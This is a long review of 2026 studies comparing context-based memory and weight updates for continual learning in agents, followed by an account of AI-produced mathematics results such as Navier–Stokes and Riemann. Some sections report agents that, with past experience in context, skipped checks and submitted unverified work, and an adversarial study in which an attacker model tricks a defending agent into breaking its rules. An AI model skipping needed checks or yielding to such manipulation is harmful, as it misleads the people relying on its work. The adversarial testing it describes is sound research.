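A high score late in a series of tasks may only mean that the model was good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run every system twice on the same tasks. In one run the system keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh each time. They define the gain as the improvement from experience, divided by the largest improvement that was possible:

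$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six fields, and each task involves something that a system can learn only by doing it. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

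These are some of the results, averaged over the six fields:

| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which looks up the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
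| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notes that the model rewrites as it works | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, a notebook that grows after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. These were leading models in spring 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so current scores may be higher.

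Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their evidence is weaker for gain than for the overall score, because with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history did, and the full-history result had a margin of error of 9 points. ACE did poorly here but raised accuracy by 15 points on one of Farhat and colleagues' sets of financial problems, so a notebook's value evidently depends a lot on the task.

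The averages also hide large differences between fields. In sales forecasting, the best system was ahead of its memoryless version by the third problem. In a task based on epidemiological studies, no system learned the hidden pattern, although experts had judged it learnable. Accidental correlations seemed to mislead the systems. This task resembles research more than the database task does, because the system has to infer a general pattern from several flawed studies and can't look up the answer.

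*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls whether earlier tasks are useful for later ones. In its specially built sequences, later tasks can reuse part of an earlier solution, some evidence or a way of working. The ordinary sequences used for comparison don't guarantee this. The tasks come from programming, online research and language reasoning. Ordinary sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the specially built sequences showed clearer differences in how well the designs learned. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

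Notes can do harm much as weight updates can, because a lesson from one kind of task may be wrong for another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on code repair. Over 27 randomly ordered sequences, an agent with one shared memory did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory. Filing each lesson under its task type raised the average score by 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1.

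### One model, with experience in context, in weights or in both

These benchmark results cover only systems that keep their experience outside the weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) at Apple and UC San Diego also tested weight updates. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent had to repair 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library, do 21 jobs with files in a simulated set of apps, make 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and correct 44 faulty database queries.

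The agent made 16 separate attempts at each task, and only these counted towards its score. It then adapted, made one or two further rounds of attempts at the same task, and adapted after each. Since the scoring came before any adaptation to the task, any improvement in the score had to come from adapting to earlier tasks. The team repeated the experiment with five random task orders.

For the context route, the program replayed whole past attempts within a limit of 75,776 tokens. Each attempt included what the environment returned and whether the attempt succeeded. The team tried keeping only successful attempts, and also tried keeping the best attempt from each round even if it failed. When the program reached the token limit, it either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones.

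To update the weights, the program trained an adapter with one of two methods. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, makes attempts more likely if they scored above the average for their round. SDPO, a form of self-distillation, resembles Shenfeld and colleagues' method, but its teacher copy receives one of the model's own successful attempts, or feedback on a failed one, instead of an expert's answer.

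These are the average success rates in per cent, using the context policy with the highest overall average:

| What adapted | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
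| Context, and weights by self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context, and weights by reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone raised success by 20.6 points, compared with 8.2 for reinforcement learning alone. Even the worst of the four context policies, at 43.5%, beat either kind of weight update alone. Self-distillation alone did slightly worse than no adaptation, mainly because it hurt performance on the apps.

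The case for combining context and weight updates is less clear. Adding reinforcement learning to the best context policy gained only 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 on the two averages, and it lowered success on the apps. With three of the four context policies, it helped in 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations of environment and task order, compared with about ten expected by chance. With the fourth policy, which kept failed attempts as well as successful ones and stopped adding attempts when the context was full, it gained 6.3 points and helped in all 20. Reinforcement learning also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two larger environments, though the team tested only one task order in each.

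The agent needed little experience to improve. Under that fourth policy on the xarray bugs, the context held attempts from only about three of the 21 earlier tasks by the end. The success rate with fixed weights was still 35.6%, compared with 13.4% with no experience. A few examples of how to work in the environment seem to have provided most of the benefit.

### Why experienced agents skipped checks

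Mirtaheri and colleagues then examined what the agents did. With past attempts in context, the agents searched the code less, read less of the apps' documentation, spent fewer turns looking around the laboratory, and finished sooner. Exploring less makes sense for anything that stays the same from task to task, such as how an app's commands work.

But the agent also dropped steps that each new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. It also left fewer attempts unfinished, so both correct and incorrect submissions became more common.

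Adding reinforcement learning restored many of these checks but not the unnecessary searching. The agent more often ran the same test before and after changing code, read data back after altering it, and inspected a substance while heating it. This is probably because the training rewards success on the current task. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, training makes checking more likely, regardless of the examples in the context.

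Self-distillation did not restore the checks as consistently. The team hypothesizes that the teacher has less need to look things up because it has often already seen a successful attempt, and that the student may learn to skip the same steps.

One of the app tasks was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In an attempt with context alone, the agent asked the three roommates for $31.25 each and submitted the job without reading the requests back. After reinforcement learning, it asked for the correct $29.75, checked the requests and then submitted. On this task, successes rose from 10 of 16 attempts to all 16, and the share of attempts with a final check rose from 6.2% to 43.8%.

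The checks cannot fully explain the improvement, since more than half of the successful attempts still had no final check. In the attempt described here, the amount was already right before the agent checked it. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the checks caused the improvement, and suggest testing this by requiring checks in some attempts and preventing them in others.

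They also tested the memory and trained adapter of some finished agents separately, on tasks the agents had already met. One agent solved 43.8% of the xarray bugs with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the memory alone. Some of what it had learned was therefore in the weights. But for the agents that had practised on the apps, the adapters alone did worse than the original model, while the memory alone kept most of the benefit.

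### An adversary that context could not handle

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *CLaaS*. In their test, an agent's instructions contain several complex rules, and a second model tries to trick the agent into breaking one. The attacker gets up to three tries per scenario and learns from the results. Without adaptation, the defending agent, Qwen3-8B, followed its rules in 27.2% of cases.

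The agent went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. At the end, its success rate across all the scenarios was 24.1% with experience in context, slightly worse than with no experience. Training an adapter with the better of two reinforcement learning methods raised the rate to 49.0%, and self-distillation raised it to 75.2%. These final figures include scenarios the agent had trained on. On groups it had not yet met, the agent averaged 61.2% with self-distillation and 28.3% with context. It also lost less of its earlier performance with self-distillation (4.2 points) than with context (8.9 points).

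Fallah and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance. The attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to obey every rule. New scenarios combine the rules in new ways, so records of earlier attacks may not help much.

The context route was also weaker here than in the Apple and San Diego experiments. It had 20,000 tokens, and the records contained the attacker's messages, the verdicts and some feedback, but not the agent's own replies. The agent therefore never saw an example of a good defence, while the self-distillation teacher saw successful replies. A fairer test would put those replies in the context too.

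Self-distillation was the best method here but did nothing useful by itself for Mirtaheri and colleagues. One possible reason is that the defending agent is already given all its rules and only has to answer, so a teacher that knows a good answer has no investigation to skip. In a code repository or a database, much of the work is investigation, which such a teacher could skip.

### Three rounds of compaction against training

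The other result in favour of weights comes from Dennis and colleagues, whose compaction test followed ten simulated programming projects. After each round of compaction, a summary about a sixth as long as the context replaced it, and the project continued with about 60,000 tokens of new work. The alternative was to train an adapter on the conversations and then ask the same questions with nothing in the context. These are the percentages of correct answers about the original conversation:

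| Kind of information | Nothing | Three rounds of compaction | Training | Original conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 31.8 | 62.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Corrections of earlier mistakes | 9.1 | 36.3 | 74.6 | 93.0 |
| Facts about the project | 7.7 | 31.5 | 78.2 | 89.3 |
| All questions | 11.8 | 36.8 | 80.4 | 90.1 |

Training preserved more than twice as much information as repeated compaction did. Preferences survived compaction best, probably because summaries tend to include explicit wishes and leave out details such as a server's address. The whole process cost about $5 per night, and the training itself took about an hour and a half on one data-centre chip.

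However, this comparison covered only one lossy way of using context. Having the original conversation in context still gave the most correct answers overall. The original and its three continuations totaled roughly 240,000 tokens, which the largest models can now hold without compaction. Dennis and colleagues' small model, though, might not have used such a long text well.

The training route also had better material. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model than the one being trained, read the complete conversations, extracted about 920 facts per project, and wrote about 18,000 short practice conversations from them. At an assumed 40 tokens per fact, the whole list of facts would take up only about 37,000 tokens and could have been put in the context. Dennis and colleagues did not run this test, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from Claude's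 extraction.

At each stage, Dennis and colleagues trained a new adapter on facts from all the conversations so far, rather than repeatedly updating the same weights. This avoids the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues saw when they trained one fact after another, but the amount of training grows with the length of the project. Dennis and colleagues did not measure whether the model's general abilities suffered.

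### What each route is good for

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), Harrington and colleagues addressed the conflict by varying how the model's environment changes. According to arxiviq's summary, they tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B and gave each the same budget at every stage. Some changes introduced a new subject, while others kept the task the same but made the facts outdated.

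No method was best at both accumulating knowledge and replacing outdated facts. Methods that rewrite the model's instructions or notes adapted quickly to each new stage but got worse on later tasks. Self-distillation and related methods accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing them, but misleading rewards easily disrupted it. Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that these methods learned from curated data between stages, and that none combined past experience in context with weight updates.

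Together, the studies suggest that context works best when the agent needs information about its surroundings and can read it in nearly its original form, such as a bug report, an app's commands or the layout of a laboratory. Weight updates help more when the agent must change how it behaves across many different situations, as in the adversarial test, or when the record has become too long to keep. This explanation came after the results were known, and the experiments also differed in how well they implemented each method. A direct test would run the adversarial task with full past attempts in context, and the programming projects with the extracted facts in context.

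Harrington and colleagues' result suggests that reinforcement learning would be the better way to train a discovery into the weights when it overturns earlier beliefs. But reinforcement learning requires a reliable reward, which a researcher who has just found something surprising usually doesn't have.

### From 44 tasks to six months

All the studies that directly compared weight updates with context used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models may use their context better, which would favour context. They may also gain more from self-distillation, a way of updating weights, as they did in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, so the results could shift in either direction at a larger scale.

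The sequences were also short, with at most 44 tasks in Mirtaheri and colleagues' main experiments and 64 in their larger environments. Their agent could keep 75,776 tokens, which is less than one day's work for the model in the earlier six-month example. These results provide little evidence of what happens once a project outgrows even a million-token window.

Weak evidence suggests that longer work favours weight updates. The database sequence was the longest of the four main sequences and the only one where reinforcement learning alone did as well as the best context policy. With a policy that dropped the oldest attempts, the final context held fewer than half of the earlier database tasks. But the difference was only 0.4 points, and the agent had just five turns per attempt, so something other than length could explain it.

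A more serious limit is that every task had an answer that a program could check. Reinforcement learning needed these checks to compare 16 attempts at the same task, and the best context policy needed them to keep only the successful attempts. Patel's objection about work that nobody can rehearse therefore applies to both context and weight updates. Fallah and colleagues' system learns from one run through each scenario, but it still gets a verdict immediately.

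*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) comes closer to real research by giving an agent a series of machine-learning research tasks. In each, the agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. The test measures whether experience from earlier tasks changes where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does. Each task still ends with a score, while in most sciences a result may take years to confirm.

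For a project lasting months, the evidence favours keeping complete records for as long as they fit and relying as little as possible on repeated summaries. Occasional training on work that has passed a check could preserve habits that no longer fit in the context. But the adapters that Mirtaheri and colleagues trained on the apps performed worse on their own than the original model, so a research team should test each update before relying on it. The team would also need to watch for skipped checks, because an agent that knows a laboratory's routines well could repeat an early mistake for weeks.

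It is less clear that either route would help an agent form a new concept. In *AhaBench* (2026), fixed-weight agents work out a hidden story, and their earlier experience varies while the later test stays the same. Experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gained 12.57 points. But every model lost much of the improvement it had shown with hints once the hints were removed, mainly because it could no longer explain the whole story. As in the epidemiological task in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, the agents had relevant experience in context but failed to draw the general explanation from it. The published results for both tests cover only fixed-weight systems, so they don't show whether training on the same experience would work better.

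## What fixed-weight models have contributed to research

If fixed weights ruled out original research, language models would have produced none, and in 2025 that was nearly the case. Gwern asked why tens of millions of users had not got a single major breakthrough out of them. That October, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

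In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. By July the research organisation Epoch AI considered it established that AI could make highly significant contributions to mathematics (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Over the next five months, AI companies announced results on far more famous problems.

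Most of the well-documented cases are in mathematics, largely because of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. People still have to judge whether the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, and whether it was worth proving.

### Counting the failures

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of the then-unreleased Astra had solved ten open problems in pure mathematics and the theory of computing. The company said work on all ten had stalled for at least ten years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. One result was that some groups are not sofic, which had been an open question. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube, and it is sofic if shuffles of finitely many objects can approximate it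 as closely as desired.

OpenAI picked the problems. Its Astra model did the mathematical reasoning, people turned the output into papers, and Astra then translated the arguments into Lean, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*. No journal had reviewed the results when OpenAI announced them. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had failed to solve, how much guidance people gave, or what the failed attempts cost.

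*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test published a month later, avoids this problem by fixing the list in advance. It presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 conjectures as the most difficult and interesting. He required that a solution be good enough for a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

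Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can run programs, pass parts of the work to copies of itself and keep notes in a persistent memory. It has no internet access, but Epoch provides the text of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The model must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate program checks that the proof settles exactly the stated conjecture. Five AI systems took the test, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

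People and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large batch of proofs that OpenAI produced with a stronger model and released that month. The low score in the original test is therefore poor evidence of what AI can do with a larger budget, but it is still useful because the test's conditions are known. At $300 per problem, a complete run costs at most $20,400, and within that limit a model found two results that Bloom would expect to see in a good journal.

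### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u and pressure p, they can be written as:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

The left side of the main equation is the fluid's acceleration. The right side contains the effects of pressure, any outside force f, and viscosity (ν), which tends to smooth the motion out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the official wording allows a smooth outside force to cause the breakdown.

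OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a vortex that spirals inwards, getting narrower and faster. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

OpenAI's researchers started the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave groups of AI agents different versions of each open problem, along with some easier problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on an easier problem and showed that a fluid without viscosity can break down even with no outside force. The researchers then put this solution into the prompts of agents working on Navier–Stokes, and moved agents to it from other problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's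 programming assistant, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The search shows, on a small scale, that text can carry one discovery forward to the next. Later agents received the solution without viscosity in their prompts and used it as the starting point for a harder one. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or about 13 million each if 10,000 agents shared the work equally. That is slightly more than the six months of experience in the earlier example. Unless the unreleased model has a much larger context window than OpenAI's products, no agent could have fit all its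 own work in context at once.

Checking the proof was harder than running Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean code and the written paper do not match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who believe the result have learned little from it so far. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could help the field after a lot of rewriting.

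There is also a dispute about who had the idea of using an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using language models to work on related equations. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on the forced case after learning about their work. OpenAI says that it covered every version of the problem from the start, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

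The published claims fall into four cases:

| | With an outside force | Without an outside force |
|---|---|---|
| No viscosity (Euler equations) | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September | OpenAI's agents, September |
| With viscosity (Navier–Stokes) | OpenAI's agents, September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

The November result would be the strongest of the four if its proof holds. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released when they published it, and nobody outside their team had reported checking it.

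### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes result. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they covered 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors. By late November, OpenAI had corrected others whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

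Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If it failed on at least 2,000, the model solved at most about one in six of the problems it tried. That is still impressive, given that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions in the manuscripts. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. If they are right, and other mathematicians find the questions worthwhile, some of this work would reach grade (b). OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked, so this is unconfirmed.

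The quality of the writing varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better.

One of the problems also shows what a released model can do. GPT-6 Astra found the first proof of a certain conjecture on 27 September. Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, then spent ten days with a colleague understanding the proof and rewriting it to make it intelligible. He posted his paper four hours after seeing that OpenAI had just published a proof of its own, according to Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*. He says his version is much better.

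### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the distribution of prime numbers to the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. He proposed that all of these inputs, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes below any point stays as close as possible to its estimated value. Many mathematicians considered his conjecture the most important open problem in their subject, and Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026.

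Alpöge had found it with Claude over about six weeks. It adapts a method that Stepanov had used for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. The method relies on zeros that count more than once. For example, (x − 1)² has a zero of multiplicity two at 1, because its derivative is also zero there. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros when they are counted this way. If it has N different zeros, each with a multiplicity of at least m, then:

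$$N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

A higher multiplicity therefore gives a tighter limit on the number of zeros. But the method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes, because there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number.

Alpöge had a toy problem that combined two quite different ideas, one of them new, and he guided the work towards a setting where something similar might succeed. In that setting, a chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another, could imitate multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or 1,000 lifts for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of similar moments. Near the end Claude "far outpaced" him, and he admits he has not mastered parts of the argument.

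He published the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. Within a day, volunteers certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had already examined. They then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

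A mistake is therefore very unlikely, but no one has yet explained the proof. Alpöge has said the code is "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. The Clay institute has not decided whether he qualifies for its prize.

### Which of these models had fixed weights

These results count against the argument only if the weights really stayed fixed, and the developers have disclosed little about this.

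| Result | Model | Weights during the work | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two FrontierMath Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra | No training step in the procedure | (a) |
| Ten open problems, August | Internal version of Astra | Not disclosed | (a) |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Unreleased OpenAI model | Agents moved to a further-trained version partway through | (a) |
| October manuscripts | The same unreleased model | Not disclosed | (a), possibly (b) for some |
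| Kogler's conjecture | GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed, but normally fixed in a released model | (a) |
| Riemann hypothesis | Internal version of Claude | Not disclosed | (a), with a possible new connection |

The Navier–Stokes case is the least clear. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and continued while the agents worked, switching them to a further-trained version when one became available. Each version may have had fixed weights while it was running, but the weights changed during the project. OpenAI has not said whether the further training included anything the agents had written about fluids. If it did, the model could have learned about the problem from training as well as from its prompts. If it didn't, the new version was better at mathematics but had only the same notes to work from.

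The Riemann proof leaves a similar gap. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, but Anthropic has not said whether that version changed over the six weeks. More importantly, Alpöge's own long-term memory kept changing throughout the project. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and could carry half-formed ideas from one day to the next even if Claude could not. The case is therefore good evidence of what a mathematician can do with a language model, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

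Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two models already available to the public, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, also proved that non-sofic groups exist soon after OpenAI announced its ten results in August. Both did so in their ordinary chat interfaces. Chat products do not update model weights during a conversation, so if the report is right, this result did not require changing weights.

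However, the proof was easier to find once people knew whether the answer was yes or no. The mathematician Terence Tao compares knowing that a solution exists to hearing a spoiler for a film. A model with web access might also have found OpenAI's proof. The two FrontierMath Erdős solutions are less famous but don't have these weaknesses, because nobody had solved those problems before and the model had no internet access.

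### Are the ideas new?

People had already posed nearly all these problems, and stating a problem well can be a large part of solving it. The novelty of the methods is harder to judge, and the evidence so far is mixed.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory is closest to completing an existing plan. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. In late October, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean code addressed the right question and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof. OpenAI has not said whether the model's weights changed during the work.

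The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. He thinks a solution to the rest of the problem is probably far off because there is no similar programme to build on. If he is right, models are good at completing long research programmes that people have laid out but have yet to show they can start one.

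Opinions about the Riemann proof are more divided. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas. In October he still thought current AI could not solve it, and expected further progress around 2050. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, says that as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares the proof to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But Zador says he is not a mathematician, and relied on an automated analysis of the text and code. Alpöge's description, in which theta lifts replace multiplicity, sounds more like the new connection that Tao mentioned.

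Either answer is a problem for the argument that fixed weights prevent original research. If the proof contained no new concepts, even the most famous problem in mathematics did not need them, and the concepts premise is false for grade (a). If it did contain new concepts, Claude supplied at least some of them. Defending the argument would require showing that all the new concepts came from Alpöge, which he denies, or that Anthropic was training Claude on the work as it progressed.

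Before August, a model solved one of Erdős's problems with a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it. Within a few days, other people had used related techniques to solve other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine. This looks like the beginning of the influence that grade (c) requires, but a few days of follow-up results are far from a research programme, and a method borrowed from another branch is a new connection more than a new concept.

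Many mathematicians worry that the flood of proofs will make new concepts rarer. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement criticising the AI companies' goals. They fear that mass-producing true and false statements will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago is more optimistic. He separates a proof from the understanding of it, and wrote after Alpöge's announcement that "Now the work on RH can begin." In his view, the model has done grade (a) and left grade (c) to whoever can work out why the proof succeeds.

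### Research that no proof checker can mark

Fewer results are documented outside mathematics, and it is harder to establish who deserves credit for them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied in *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group had already recognised what was unusual about the system, Claude may only have helped to explain someone else's discovery, which would be grade (a) at most. Neither account establishes how much of the insight came from the model. Anthropic has not said whether the model's weights stayed fixed, but this hardly matters here, because the most important information came from people who had been learning about the system for years.

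The most direct test of open-ended research had a negative result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two machine-learning papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

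This fits the view that models can carry out research without being able to tell whether it has answered an interesting question. But two questions are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since. The study also can't show that fixed weights caused the failure. The researchers had spent months on their questions and knew what a convincing answer would look like. An agent might lack that judgement because it hadn't spent months on the questions, because its training never rewarded good judgement, or because its instructions left out something the researchers took for granted. One could distinguish these explanations by giving the agent the researchers' notes and failed attempts, then checking whether its results improved.

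The contrast with mathematics suggests how important the verifier is. OpenAI's model could fail on thousands of problems and still produce hundreds of useful results, because Lean or a mathematician could identify the valid proofs. Nobody can sort through thousands of machine-learning papers in the same way when their value depends on whether the question was worth asking.

### Which versions of the argument survive

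Gwern's comparison with amnesia was meant to explain a lack of breakthroughs, but breakthroughs have since arrived. It is not certain that the weights were fixed in the largest ones. Anyone relying on that doubt would have to assume that the companies' undisclosed training made the difference each time, and would also have to explain the two problems that GPT-6 Astra solved under Epoch's rules. If solving a hard, open problem counts as original research, then a fixed-weight model can do original research.

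Lee's argument about hunches still holds in a narrower form. Thousands of agents worked on Navier–Stokes by exchanging messages and summaries, and these handovers did not stop them from solving a problem that people had failed to solve for about 90 years. But mathematics is unusually easy to write down, and people still supplied some of the most valuable hunches. Alpöge says he realised that Navier–Stokes would be solved when he looked closely at how an earlier AI proof handled a different equation. In another result, he recognised a weaker version of the method he would later use on the Riemann hypothesis. Lee expects a fixed-weight model to miss vague associations like these.

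These results have little bearing on Patel's claim that models do not improve on the job, which concerns a different ability. A model can prove a theorem without having learned how a particular laboratory prepares its slides. The results do weaken his argument that an automated researcher would first have to be able to learn on the job, at least for research that consists mainly of proofs.

Sutton and Javed can also accept all the mathematical results, since Sutton had already treated mathematics as a special case. The enzyme work bears more directly on their argument, but it depended on information that people had gathered.

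Byrnes's argument is the least affected, because the models in his sealed datacenter would have to keep building new sciences for 100 years. The longest continuous effort by agents here lasted under four days, and the longest collaboration lasted about six weeks, during which a mathematician kept track of the work. Both included short chains in which one new result made the next possible, which the strictest reading of the accumulation premise rules out. A harder test would be to give a fixed-weight model the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof and ask it for the ideas that make the proof work. If mathematicians then used those ideas on other problems, and later copies of the model built further theory on them from notes alone, that would be strong evidence against the accumulation premise.

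## Whether learning during the search produces more discoveries

The most direct way to test whether fixed weights limit discovery is to give a model the same open problem twice, once with fixed weights and once with weights that change as it learns from its attempts. Since late 2025, several groups have done this, mostly on problems where a computer can score a proposed solution within minutes.

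### Search with fixed weights

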